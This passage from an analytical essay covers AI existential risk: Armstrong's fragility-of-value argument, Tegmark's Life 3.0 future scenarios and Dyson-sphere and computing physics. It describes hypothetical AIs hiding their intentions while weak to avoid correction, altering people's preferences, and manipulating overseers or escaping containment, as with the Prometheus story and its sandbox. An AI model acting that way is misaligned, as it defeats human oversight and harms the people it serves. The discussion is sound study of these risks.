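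Leaving something off the list can be as bad as defining it wrongly. An AI will give up any amount of an unlisted thing for a tiny gain in a listed one. If the programmers left out breathable air, the AI might sacrifice the atmosphere to make slightly more art, and people would then lose the other 98 things too.

MIRI's claim is limited to "some cases", and its two percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured them. The example above also assumes that unconscious imitations are possible and easy to make, which some readers will doubt. Still, it would be hard to know in advance which definitions had to be perfect. Armstrong notes that even the best human software has about one error in every ten thousand lines. At that rate, a million-line description of human values would contain about 100 errors. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of spoiling something essential, the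 chance that none would do so would be about 13 per cent. Programmers tolerate errors in ordinary software because they can usually fix them later.

### Learning values instead of writing them out

The argument looks most dated where it assumes that people must write out their values in full. MIRI's description calls for "encoding the entire system of human values", including every ambiguous term and borderline case, and Armstrong concludes that programmers may have to solve "nearly all of moral philosophy". But children learn to behave decently without anyone having solved moral philosophy, and machines can learn from examples too. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, says that current AI gets its values from the examples people give it and not from what they tell it. Ethics Unwrapped quotes a book by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who observes that modern systems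 are much less rigid than earlier AI. Today's chatbots will usually understand that someone shopping for a bike wants one that works.

Learning from people has its own problems, though. The Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?* reports the writer Adam Elkus's objection to an idea he attributed to the AI researcher Stuart Russell, that programmers can avoid deciding whose values count by having machines observe human behaviour. Elkus asked whether a machine could learn about American race relations by watching *The Birth of a Nation*, a film that glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. If Armstrong is right that an AI must be much more moral than people, copying them is not enough. Someone has to choose which examples are good, and Elkus argues that very few values are universal.

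Behaviour is also ambiguous evidence of what a person wants. A man who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or he may have lost on purpose to please his daughter. The moves could be the same in both cases. Armstrong's 2018 paper with Sören Mindermann, *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argued that an observer cannot recover people's preferences from behaviour alone, even by favouring simple explanations. The observer also needs assumptions about how people fall short of what they want.

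In his article, Armstrong also replies that a machine can understand what people meant without caring about it. The spam filter might realise that its programmers would be horrified, but it would still try to eliminate spam. Armstrong writes, "Its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been." Con artists, similarly, often understand their victims' wishes very well. A chatbot's grasp of unstated conditions is therefore good evidence of what it understands but much weaker evidence of what motivates it. Armstrong expects a badly programmed AI to hide its intentions while it is weak, which would make it hard to correct. This behaviour follows from the drive for self-preservation that Barrat describes.

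But this reply assumes that the AI already has a goal that is both fixed and wrong. Designers might instead build a machine that is unsure what people want, asks them and accepts correction. They would have to get its willingness to be corrected right, which may be very hard, but they could leave many of its other values for later. A comment under the LessWrong announcement, replying to AGI researcher Ben Goertzel's review of the book, also proposes dividing the problem into smaller ones, such as keeping an AI's goals stable and limiting its impact on the world. An AI that changed the world very little would not need a complete theory of the good.

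The objection therefore refutes the claim that people must write down every value before they can build a safe AI, but it does little to weaken the case for the fragility of value. A learned goal can have gaps too, and if the AI is powerful and nobody can correct it, one gap could still lead to the loss of nearly everything people value. The disagreement is then about whether people will be able to correct such an AI, and for how long.

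### Survival in a worse future

An AI with the wrong goal might kill everyone, but it might also keep them alive. *Smarter Than Us* considers an AI whose job is to increase human happiness. If the AI measured happiness by survey, the most efficient method might be to publicly execute anyone who reported being unhappy, because the survivors would soon learn to say they were happy. If it measured a chemical marker in the brain, it could forcibly inject everyone with the chemical. Nobody would have to die in the second case, and the human species could survive indefinitely.

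The human species would survive the injections, but people would lose most of what makes up their lives now, including their friendships, their work and any say in what happens to them. If this were irreversible, it would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. It would also matter on a person-affecting view, because the people harmed would be alive to experience it. Barrat mentions similar fates but worries mainly about machines that kill people. Armstrong thinks the same mistake can lead to either a bad future with people in it or a future without them.

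The people in such a future might not even object. "The AI will be compelled to change our preferences to best reach its goal," Armstrong writes. Suppose people tell an AI to give them whatever they want, and one woman has always dreamed of a trip round the world. Making her content to sit in a chair may cost less than sending her on the trip, and afterwards she would truthfully say that she had everything she wanted. Asking people whether they are satisfied would therefore not reveal what they had lost, and one would have to judge the outcome by the values they held before the AI changed them.

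This makes it difficult to protect human values, because they also change without machines. Many Europeans in 1700 would have regarded today's views on religion and marriage as a disaster, yet few people now wish their ancestors could have made their own views permanent. A change in values is therefore not necessarily a loss. The woman in the chair seems to have lost something because the machine altered her for its own convenience, whereas people who change their minds after argument and experience may have learned something. Any machine meant to respect human values would have to recognise this difference, which is hard to define.

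### Extinction, future lives and space

MIRI's description of the book also mentions a possible future full of joy, art and compassion, with "beings living worthwhile and wonderful lives", if people can define a good world and describe it perfectly to a computer. A mistake could mean losing that future. Most of those lives would presumably belong to future generations. "Beings" could include non-human successors, and the sentence gives no date or place, so it could apply to the Earth next century or to a settled galaxy.

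The passages from *Smarter Than Us* that readers posted on Goodreads are mostly about power, programming and morality. Space comes up only in a note about the author, which lists existential risk and "long-term space exploration" among his research interests. Readers post the lines that strike them, so these passages are weak evidence of what the rest of the book covers.

The August article is more explicit about extinction and narrower in scope. Besides describing the spam filter that kills everyone, Armstrong ends by calling for more work on safety, in both design and policy, if people don't want their helpful machines "helpfully removing us from the world". He makes a weaker claim than Barrat about how likely this is. He says it is uncertain whether AIs could become so powerful, or would be dangerous if they did, but that both are probable enough that nobody should dismiss the risk. The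 article does not mention future generations, and its only reference to space is the moon landing, as an example of what human brains have achieved.

Armstrong could easily have said more about space. In 2013 he and Anders Sandberg, a colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, had published *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper on how a civilisation could spread between galaxies. They imagined robots taking apart the planet Mercury and using the material to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The first collectors would power the construction of more, so the work would speed up and take only about three decades. The swarm would then launch small probes from fixed launchers, and each probe would need fuel only to slow down at its destination. There it would build copies of itself from local material and send them on through the galaxy.

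Faster probes could reach more galaxies, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that probes at half the speed of light could reach more than 100 million galaxies, and that probes at 99 per cent of it could reach about 4 billion. They estimated that the launches would need about six hours of the Sun's output, which gives their paper, "Eternity in Six Hours", its title. These are estimates of what known physics seems to allow. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that would still work after millions of years in space.

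The paper is mainly about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of aliens if intelligent life is common. If spreading between galaxies is this easy, aliens from millions of other galaxies could have arrived here by now, which makes their absence even harder to explain.

The paper shows how far the consequences of a mistake about values could spread, since the same probes could carry a good civilisation or a worthless one. But the fragility of value concerns the fraction of worth that survives, so the kind of mistake is the same whether 99 per cent is lost from one town or from 4 billion galaxies. Armstrong could therefore explain this idea to general readers without mentioning space.

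The absence of aliens also bears on whether human values would survive elsewhere if people lost them here. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, part of a LessWrong discussion of an essay by Yudkowsky on the fragility of value, one reader argued that all naturally evolved creatures are fragile and must come to value protecting themselves. Values like ours may therefore be common on many planets, the reader thought, even though a designed machine might care only about paper clips. But wanting to protect oneself is a very small part of what people value, and a species could share that with us while caring nothing for art or compassion. And if Armstrong and Sandberg are right about how easy it is to travel between galaxies, the fact that we see no aliens is some evidence that there are few such species, or at least few that set out to settle other galaxies.

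## Futures with and without humans in Life 3.0

Barrat wants to prevent human extinction, and Armstrong worries about any future, with or without people, that has lost what people value. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes twelve possible futures and asks readers which they would choose. Humans have disappeared in three of them, one of which he presents as an ending some people might welcome.

He can do this because he defines life very broadly, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate. In Scientific American's *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, an excerpt from the book, he divides life into three stages. Life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolves both its hardware (its body) and its software (its skills and knowledge). Life 2.0, which includes people, evolves its hardware but designs much of its software through learning. Life 3.0 would design both.

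Machines could be alive by this definition, so life could continue after human extinction through successors, meaning machines or altered humans that outlast ordinary people. But the assemblers that destroy the Earth in Barrat's story also copy themselves and would probably count as life, so a successor has to be more than alive to be worth having.

### The Omega Team

The book opens with a story in which the Omega Team, a group inside a technology company, has secretly built an AI called Prometheus. The team starts Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning and sets it to redesign itself. At first it is slightly worse than its makers at programming AI systems, but it works far faster, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has far exceeded their benchmarks. That night the tenth version begins earning money under fictitious names on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small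 tasks. The team doubles its money every eight hours until it is making about a million dollars a day, and then looks for another business to avoid attracting attention.

The team next launches an animation company, which brings in more than $100 million a day after three months. It sells Prometheus's inventions through firms that seem unconnected. It also launches free news channels, first to win people's trust. About two years after Prometheus started, the team begins using the channels to try to change people's minds. Country after country elects parties that support seven slogans, six of which weaken the state. A charitable alliance backed by the team's companies gradually takes over the work of governments, until a single power runs the planet for the first time in history.

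Most people in the story are better off. Before Prometheus, the poorest half of the world earned only about 4 per cent of global income, so the team could double their incomes at a cost of the same amount again. But voters don't know who is behind the parties they elect, and the few dictators and others who resist violently fall in coups or uprisings. Tegmark ends the story without revealing what the team plans to do with its power. Everyone's future depends on the intentions of a few unelected people whom nobody can remove. The team's members joined the project because they were convinced that someone less idealistic would otherwise get there first, but a less idealistic team might believe the same about them.

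The other danger is that Prometheus might escape. The team doesn't know how Prometheus's goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they keep it off the Internet and run its programs inside a simulated computer, Pandora's Box, which they wipe after every task. They give up the market for computer games because a game needs full access to the player's machine. They also refuse to build robotic factories that Prometheus could control directly. The precautions work throughout the story, though in *Prometheus Wired*, a critical review, Impett says Tegmark insists that Prometheus would eventually escape.

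These precautions protect the team much better from dangerous code than from dangerous advice. The team regards text and films as safe because people can understand them. But Prometheus also writes the team's business plan, chooses its political candidates and designs its data centres in minute detail. If Prometheus had a goal of its own, it could pursue that goal without an Internet connection, through recommendations the team was happy to follow while still believing it was in charge.

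In Overcoming Bias' *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of Tegmark's story. He remarks that a small team, which the world apparently finds unthreatening, "somehow knows" how to start a machine improving itself. Speed matters because rivals could catch up if progress took years instead of a weekend. According to a reader's detailed notes on the book, sive.rs' *Life 3.0*, Tegmark agrees that a slow takeoff would make several competing powers more likely. A world dictatorship would then be harder to set up, but each competitor would have its own machine to contain.

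### Twelve futures

Chapter 5 looks at what might follow over the next 10,000 years. Many of its scenarios are pleasant, and Tegmark explains why by comparing humanity to a student seeking career advice. He asks such students where they want to be in ten years, and he would be upset if one replied that she might be in a cancer ward or run over by a truck. He thinks humanity gives much the same answer by making nearly all its films about the future dystopian.

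Undark's *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia* (2017) mentions that the book compiles the scenarios in a "handy table". Conn (2017) summarises all twelve in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* for the Future of Life Institute, and the consultancy Innovation Vista sorts them by whether a superintelligence exists and what happens to people. The answers below come from their summaries. Cyborgs are hybrids of human and machine, and uploads are human minds running on computers.

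| Scenario | Does a superintelligence exist? | Do humans survive? | Who is in control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Yes | Yes | No single party; property rights keep the peace |
| Benevolent Dictator | Yes | Yes | The AI, openly |
| Egalitarian Utopia | No | Yes | Humans, cyborgs and uploads, without private property |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | Yes | Humans, except that the AI blocks any rival superintelligence |
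| Protector God | Yes | Yes | The AI, in hiding; people feel in control |
| Enslaved God | Yes | Yes | The humans who confine the AI |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | The AI |
| Descendants | Yes | No | The AIs |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | The AI |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human surveillance state |
| Reversion | No | Yes | Humans, without modern technology |
| Self-Destruction | No | No | Nobody |

People survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve scenarios. He chose the scenarios to start a discussion, and some may be far more likely than others, while some may be impossible. The count therefore doesn't mean that people have a 75 per cent chance of surviving.

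People's lives also differ greatly between the scenarios in which humans survive. In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, the AI divides the Earth into sectors for people with different tastes, such as art, learning, parties, wilderness and various religions. A few rules, such as a ban on harming others, apply everywhere, and each sector adds its own. People can choose where to live, but not who makes the universal rules. In the Zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, and they lament their fate.

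A superintelligence exists alongside people in six scenarios, but people clearly control it only in Enslaved God. This is roughly the Omega Team's arrangement, and it has the same two dangers. In his 2018 talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, Tegmark warned that absolute power corrupts those who hold it and that the AI could outsmart them. He also acknowledged that people might have moral qualms about confining it, which would be serious if the machine had feelings.

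### Conquerors and Self-Destruction

In Conquerors, an AI takes control, decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them by a method they don't understand. This is much like Barrat's ending, except that Tegmark doesn't specify how the AI kills everyone, so his version doesn't depend on molecular assemblers but gives a sceptic less to examine.

Barrat used field mice to explain how an AI could do this without malice, and Tegmark uses ants. In Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he asked the host, Ira Flatow, to imagine running a hydroelectric project and finding an anthill in the area he was about to flood. Flatow said he could rescue the ants. When Tegmark asked whether he really would, Flatow replied that he would first think about whether to flood the area at all. His answers didn't quite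 suit Tegmark's purpose, but they brought out an assumption of the Conquerors scenario, that the AI either doesn't care about people at all or considers them dangerous. An AI that cared even a little might spare them if doing so took almost no resources.

John Wyatt's review, Tech Human's *Life 3.0*, quotes a more general argument from the book. Tegmark calls humans "a historical accident" and doubts that they are the best solution to any precise problem in physics. A machine like Minsky's, which turns the Earth into computers, would gain by taking people apart, because a human body does very few calculations for its weight compared with an ideal computer. So would an AI with almost any goal defined only by physical quantities, such as energy or the arrangement of particles. The argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is to protect people, but its programmers would have to define "people"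 and "protect", and Armstrong shows how badly those definitions could go wrong. Tegmark thinks purely physical goals are the only ones programmers can currently write that are sure to stay well defined as an AI grows more intelligent.

In the Self-Destruction scenario, people drive themselves extinct before anyone builds superintelligence, perhaps through nuclear war or engineered diseases in the middle of a climate crisis. The scenario is a reminder that stopping AI would not by itself make people safe. Even a small annual risk adds up over 10,000 years. If the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000 every year, humanity's chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 22,000, and at 1 in 10,000 a year it would be about 37 per cent. The real risk won't stay constant, and people could reduce it, possibly with help from AI. In the prelude, the Omega Team uses its films and news channels to build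 support for nuclear disarmament.

### Descendants

In Descendants, AIs also replace people, but Conn writes that they give us "a graceful exit" and that we come to see them as worthy descendants, much as parents take pride in a child smarter than themselves. According to the notes on sive.rs, the AIs end poverty and phase people out through a worldwide one-child policy, and the last humans feel they are the most fortunate generation ever.

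If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, without anyone having to die early. Going from the roughly 7.5 billion people alive in 2017 to one person would take about 33 generations, or about 1,000 years at 30 years per generation.

In Descendants, unlike in Barrat's story, humanity goes extinct without anyone being killed. On the person-affecting view that Bostrom considered, this does fairly little harm, since everyone who exists lives well and loses mainly the freedom to have a larger family. People who count all possible future lives equally usually disagree with that view about how bad extinction is, but they might also accept this scenario if the machines had good lives and there were enough of them.

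The case for Descendants rests largely on the comparison with children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reports that Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, made this comparison in 2025 when he asked whether parents would want a button that could turn a child off for doing the wrong thing. Most would be horrified, but they would also want somebody to stop a grown child from killing the rest of the family, which is partly why societies have police and prisons. The button is horrifying because a child has feelings and a life of its own, and people disagree about whether an AI has either.

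Hanson gives a different argument in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He says that once some people live in space and others on Earth, each group might have reason to take its own side, but before then nobody has a general evolutionary reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant and not the other. He thinks the same is true of humans and AIs. AIs would be descendants who spread through the range of possible minds instead of through physical space, and he calls them "mind children," a phrase he borrows from Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky.

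However, he makes an exception for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. With AI, this exception seems to cover nearly everyone. If humans settled space, some families would still have descendants there, but in the Descendants scenario every family eventually dies out. A parent who wants her own line to continue has a reason to object now, before any such AI exists.

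Some people in the industry hope to avoid the problem by becoming machines themselves. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically, because they could upload their consciousness instead. Nobody can do this yet, and it is unclear whether an upload would be the same person or a copy that outlived the original. If it were the same person, uploading would be much easier to accept than the Descendants scenario, because those who chose it would not be replaced by anyone else.

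Tegmark finds the comparison with children attractive. A caller to Science Friday said that parents don't try to dictate what the next generation will look like and just hope they have done a good job. Tegmark agreed that people could be proud of machines that carried on their ideals and remembered them, but said they would feel very differently if they had given birth to Adolf Hitler. Parents therefore put great effort into the values they teach, and he thinks the makers of intelligent machines should do the same.

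In his 2018 talk, Tegmark asked how people could tell that the AIs had really adopted their best values and were not tricking them. The last humans would find this hard to know. An AI that wanted the Earth for itself might find it easier to charm people than to fight them. Their pride in their successors would then be part of its strategy, like the contentment of Armstrong's woman in the chair.

Tegmark also asked about people who don't want humanity to go extinct. Their objection is hard to answer because extinction requires everyone to take part. If a single town kept having two or three children per couple, the human species would continue. The AIs could let the town carry on, and humans would not disappear, or they could force it to stop, and the exit would no longer be graceful. The Descendants scenario keeps its appeal only if everyone agrees to it for about a thousand years.

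### The reader poll

*Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) asks readers what sort of future they want, including whether superintelligence should exist, who should be in control if it does, and whether life should spread into space. It also asks them to choose among the twelve scenarios. The Future of Life Institute published the first 14,866 people's answers as charts and said it would update them regularly.

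The percentages measure the preferences of the participants, not of humanity, because the participants chose to take a survey that accompanied a book about AI. A random sample of the same size would measure public opinion to within about 0.8 percentage points. But if one person in ten in the general population favoured Descendants, and these people were five times as likely as others to take the survey, they would make up about 36 per cent of the respondents, however many people responded.

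The choices are also hard to interpret. Participants could answer after reading Conn's summary, which gives most scenarios a single sentence. And preferring a scenario is different from being willing to try for it. Someone might think Protector God would be the best scenario to live in, but oppose building any superintelligence because she thought Conquerors was more likely.

Wyatt doubts that people can freely choose anything, including the goals of life, if they are purely physical, as Tegmark believes. This old question about free will doesn't need to be settled here, because a decision whether to build a machine changes what happens next even if the decision had physical causes.

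In September and October 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters wanted strong regulation of AI development, and that a majority did not support developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable. A national survey is a better guide to public opinion than a poll of a book's readers, though this one came from an organisation that campaigns for regulation.

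That October the institute also called for a prohibition on superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton among the first to sign, along with five Nobel laureates. Tegmark explained the need for urgent action in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). In 2017 he had told Science Friday that he thought stopping technology was impossible. According to the notes on sive.rs, he argues that only a global totalitarian state could make everyone give up a broad range of technology, and that any country that refused would grow rich and powerful enough to take over.

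A ban on superintelligence is narrower than this, and in 2017 Tegmark supported a narrow ban on autonomous weapons, citing the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. But the state in his 1984 scenario also bans only certain kinds of AI research, and it needs Orwellian surveillance to enforce the ban. Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence therefore have to explain how they would enforce it with less surveillance.

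### Why consciousness decides the matter

The 2017 survey also asked whether people would want an AI helper to be conscious. Tegmark defines consciousness as subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red or be in pain. He uses "zombie" for a machine that behaves as if it had experiences but has none.

In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about *Life 3.0* (2017), Max Tegmark calls consciousness a "red herring" for anyone worried about what a machine might do to them. Someone running from a heat-seeking missile doesn't care whether it feels anything. The book's Conquerors scenario and the dangers Barrat describes could therefore happen with or without conscious machines.

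Consciousness matters to Tegmark because he thinks nothing has value without it. He says in the same interview that conscious beings give meaning to the universe, rather than the reverse, and that galaxies are beautiful only because someone sees them. If zombies replaced everyone and filled space with magnificent buildings, nobody would be there to enjoy them, and he would consider the whole cosmos a "waste of space".

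Descendants could therefore turn out in two ways that look the same from outside. If the machines are conscious, their lives might be as rich as ours or richer. If they are not, Tegmark considers the outcome close to the worst he can imagine, because all value disappears for good while the last humans die happy, believing that their children will inherit the Earth. Self-Destruction might be less bad, since many animals that can feel would probably survive it. Only a future full of suffering would clearly be worse. MIRI used consciousness as an example of a part of human values that programmers might define wrongly, but Tegmark thinks all the other parts depend on it.

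Tegmark defends the importance of experience with a hospital example in *Max Tegmark*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. A surgeon offers to operate on you using a drug that stops you moving but leaves you in excruciating pain, followed by another that erases your memory of it. You would behave just as you would under an ordinary anaesthetic. Almost everyone would refuse, so they must care about experience itself as well as its effects on what they do.

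This shows that experience matters, but not that it is the only thing that matters. Some people think a healthy forest is better than a poisoned one even if no creature ever sees either. Tegmark could agree and still object to zombies, because most of what people hope their successors would have, such as love, curiosity and enjoyment, requires somebody to feel it.

If machines can be conscious, Descendants becomes more attractive, but Enslaved God, in which humans survive, starts to look like actual slavery. In the podcast, Tegmark asks whether people might prefer an unconscious household robot so that they needn't feel guilty about giving it boring chores or switching it off. Someone could quite reasonably want unconscious helpers and still want humanity's successors to be conscious.

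### No accepted test

The most serious practical objection is that there is no accepted way to tell whether a machine is conscious. In the podcast, Tegmark describes three views. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and others treat consciousness and intelligence as the same thing, so anything that acts conscious is conscious. Many AI researchers Tegmark knows think machines will always be unconscious zombies. Tegmark agrees with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch that some information processing is conscious and some is not, and he hopes somebody will find an equation that distinguishes the two.

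If Dennett is right, convincing successors have experiences, and if the sceptical researchers are right, no machine ever will, so people who hold either view don't need a test. Only Tegmark's view leaves open whether the successors in Descendants would have experiences, which makes that scenario risky.

Tegmark points to evidence that complex processing can go on without experience, at least in the human brain. He estimates that about 10 megabytes of information a second arrive through the eyes, and people are aware of very little of what the brain does with it. They also don't notice how the brain regulates their heartbeat. When they read a word, they become aware of the word but not of the computation that recognised it.

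Tegmark says that scientists can test any theory of consciousness that makes predictions. They could use a theory to predict from a brain scan which of two pictures a volunteer had noticed, then ask the volunteer whether the prediction was right. Tegmark thinks people may also have experiences too complex to hold in memory and report later, which this method would miss. Testing a theory on machines is much harder, because an AI trained on human writing could give a moving description of its feelings whether or not it had any, so the description would be weak evidence that it did.

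Researchers would have to assume that a pattern of processing that is conscious in a brain is also conscious in a computer. Tegmark assumes this because he thinks only the pattern matters, not the material. But experiments on human volunteers can't confirm it, because all the volunteers have brains made of the same material, so a theory could pass every test on people and still be wrong about machines.

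Tegmark replies that the question is difficult but scientific, and that researchers have been "a little bit lazy" about it. He expects that people could build AGI without understanding consciousness, but says they should understand it first if they want the result to be good. He is also wary of anyone who assumes that machines can't feel, because people have said the same about lobsters and slaves, usually when it suited them.

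His reply is a good reason to do the research, but it is also a reason to reject Descendants until the research succeeds. People who wrongly treated conscious machines as tools could cause terrible suffering, but they could stop once they discovered their mistake. If they handed the world to zombies they believed were conscious, nobody would be left to discover the error. Bostrom's calculation that safety matters far more than speed applies here too, so even someone eager for conscious successors should be willing to wait.

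### If the successors are conscious

Even if researchers solved this problem and proved that the AIs were conscious and happy, human extinction might still be bad. When the last speaker of a language dies, her grandchildren may be living happily with another language that has a larger literature and more people to talk to. Many people still feel that something has been lost, although it is hard to name anyone who is worse off. The end of humanity would be a much greater loss of the same kind.

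Tegmark's own ethics leaves room for this. According to the notes on sive.rs, he draws four principles from the ethical views of many thinkers. The first is to maximise positive experience and minimise suffering, the second is that experiences should be diverse, and the third is that conscious beings should be free to pursue their own goals. The fourth, legacy, favours futures that most people today would consider happy and rules out those that nearly everyone would consider terrible. Conscious successors could fully satisfy the first principle. Diversity counts against Descendants, because a world with both humans and AIs would contain more kinds of experience than a world with AIs alone. Freedom also counts against it if anyone still wants children.

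Whether Descendants satisfies Tegmark's legacy principle depends on what most people today think of it, and he is unsure how much their opinion should count. He asks whether we would want people from 1,500 years ago to have much influence over how the world works today. If not, he says, it is hard to see why we should impose our ethics on beings that may be far more intelligent than we are. But people in the sixth century could have given up all influence over our morals and still wanted to have descendants. Someone today can likewise leave ethics to future beings and still ask that humans be among those who decide.

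People can have successors and still survive. Several of Tegmark's scenarios include both humans and superintelligent machines, and in Libertarian Utopia they live together peacefully. An AI that could give everyone in the last human generation a wonderful life could presumably do the same for their children.

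## Cosmic settlement in Life 3.0

Tegmark's twelve scenarios cover the next 10,000 years. He then devotes the sixth of the book's eight chapters, "Our Cosmic Endowment: The Next Billion Years and Beyond", to how much of the universe life could eventually fill. The chapter covers pages 203 to 248, about an eighth of the 364 pages Undark lists for the book.

He also uses cosmic language elsewhere. SuperSummary, which publishes study guides, quotes a passage from page 29 about the hope that life will fill a largely lifeless cosmos and flourish there "for billions or trillions of years". Chapter 6 covers the physics behind this hope. Tegmark's *Our Next Billion Years* (2017), a long extract from the book on the same subject, appeared in Discover magazine in October 2017.

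Tegmark thinks the distant future is in some ways easier to analyse than the near future, because the laws of physics limit what any technology can do. But these limits can't be used to predict what technology will actually achieve or when, since it may fall far short of them.

Tegmark reasons that a civilisation with the best technology physics allows could do more only by getting more matter, so it would have to expand into space. This assumes that it would always want to do more, but it might be content with its population and comforts and stay at home. The reasoning resembles Omohundro's account of an AI's drive for resources, which Barrat used to explain why a machine might take the Earth apart. Tegmark is hopeful about expansion because he imagines life that people would be glad to see spread.

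### A shell around the Sun

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed rearranging Jupiter into a shell around the Sun, which would catch all the Sun's light and give our descendants somewhere to live. Tegmark says that a Dyson sphere the size of the Earth's orbit would have about 500 million times the Earth's surface area. The orbit's radius is about 149.6 million kilometres and the Earth's is about 6,371 kilometres, a ratio of about 23,500. Because a sphere's area grows with the square of its radius, the Dyson sphere would have about 550 million times the Earth's surface area, slightly more than Tegmark's figure.

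Living on the sphere would be difficult. A hollow shell exerts no gravity on anything inside it, so people on the inner surface would fall into the Sun. On the outer surface the Sun would hold them down, but only weakly. Tegmark mentions designs where gravity would be about 10,000 times weaker than people are used to, which would fit a sphere two and a half times as wide as the Earth's orbit. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, gravity would be about 1,650 times weaker, and a 70-kilogram person would weigh about as much as a golf ball does on Earth. He grants that today's humans would find such a place disorienting at best and impossible at worst, and suggests that other forms of life might thrive there.

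Spreading Jupiter's mass over a sphere around the Sun at the Earth's distance would give nearly seven tonnes per square metre. That much rock would make a wall two or three metres thick, but Jupiter is mostly hydrogen and helium, which are unsuitable for building walls. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity would also take the Sun's entire output for at least 170 years. A ring of separate habitats orbiting the Sun would be much easier to build, and engineers could add more rings later at different angles. Physics allows both designs, but nobody knows how to build either on this scale.

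### Getting energy out of matter

Even a perfect Dyson sphere would waste nearly all the energy in the Sun. Einstein's equation E = mc² gives the energy E in a mass m, where c is the speed of light, about 300 million metres a second. One kilogram of anything therefore contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The table gives Tegmark's estimates of how much of this energy different processes release.

| Process | Share of the mass released as energy | Has it happened? |
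|---|---|---|
| Digesting a candy bar | 0.00000001% | Every day |
| Splitting uranium in a reactor | 0.08% | Yes, in power stations |
| Fusion in the Sun, over its normal lifetime | About 0.08% | Yes, but nobody collects more than a sliver of it |
| Matter falling into a spinning black hole | Up to 42% | Yes, in nature |
| A "sphalerizer" | Nearly 100% | No |

The figure for the Sun is easy to check. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so over ten billion years it will release about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules. Its mass is equivalent to about 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ joules, so it will release about 0.07 per cent of that energy. The share can't be much higher, because the Sun will swell into a red giant after using only about a tenth of its hydrogen.

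Gas falling towards a black hole speeds up, collides with other gas and becomes so hot that it gives off huge amounts of radiation. This is how quasars, the brilliant centres of some distant galaxies, shine. Tegmark suggests building a Dyson sphere around the black hole, at a safe distance, to catch the radiation. The faster the hole spins, the closer gas can orbit before plunging in, and the more energy it releases first. According to general relativity, the gas releases 1 − √(8/9), or about 6 per cent, of its mass as energy if the hole does not spin, and 1 − 1/√3, or about 42 per cent, if it spins as fast as possible. At 99.8 per cent of the maximum spin, the share is about 32 per cent.

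At the full 42 per cent, a kilogram of fuel would yield about 500 times as much energy as a kilogram of the Sun ever will. The theory is well established, but the power station is hypothetical. The nearest black hole astronomers have found is more than 1,500 light-years away, so engineers would have to travel there or make one.

The sphalerizer is far more speculative. It would squeeze matter until it reached a couple of quadrillion degrees, when a process involving "sphalerons" should turn most of its quarks, the particles inside atomic nuclei, into lighter particles and energy. The standard theory of particle physics predicts this process, but no experiment has observed it. Tegmark argues that it already happened in the early universe, which was once that hot. A sphalerizer, however, would also need a way to contain matter at that temperature.

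### The limit on computing

Tegmark takes his limit on computing speed from Seth Lloyd, a specialist in quantum computing at MIT. In quantum theory, a system with energy E needs a time of at least h/4E to change from one state to a completely distinguishable one, where h is Planck's constant, about 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If each operation needs one such change, a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations a second. A one-kilogram computer that used all the energy in its mass would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, which Tegmark rounds to 5 × 10⁵⁰.

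Such a computer would hold as much energy as a 21-megaton bomb, and its designers would have to contain that energy while they read out the answers. Tegmark also describes a less extreme version made of ordinary atoms, each storing one bit and communicating by electromagnetic radiation. It could perform about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, ten billion times fewer than the first design but vastly more than any existing machine. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain, one kilogram could then simulate 5 × 10²³ brains, if someone could power and cool it.

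Tegmark says that the upper limit on computing power is 36 orders of magnitude beyond his own computer, and that we'll reach it in "a couple of centuries" if computing power keeps doubling every couple of years. The arithmetic is right, since 36 orders of magnitude is about 120 doublings, or 240 years, but no physical law guarantees the doublings. His comparisons with his own computer are also loose. One implies that it performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and another that its processor performs 5 × 10⁹. These figures differ by a factor of 100,000, which is small compared with 36 orders of magnitude.

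### Seed probes

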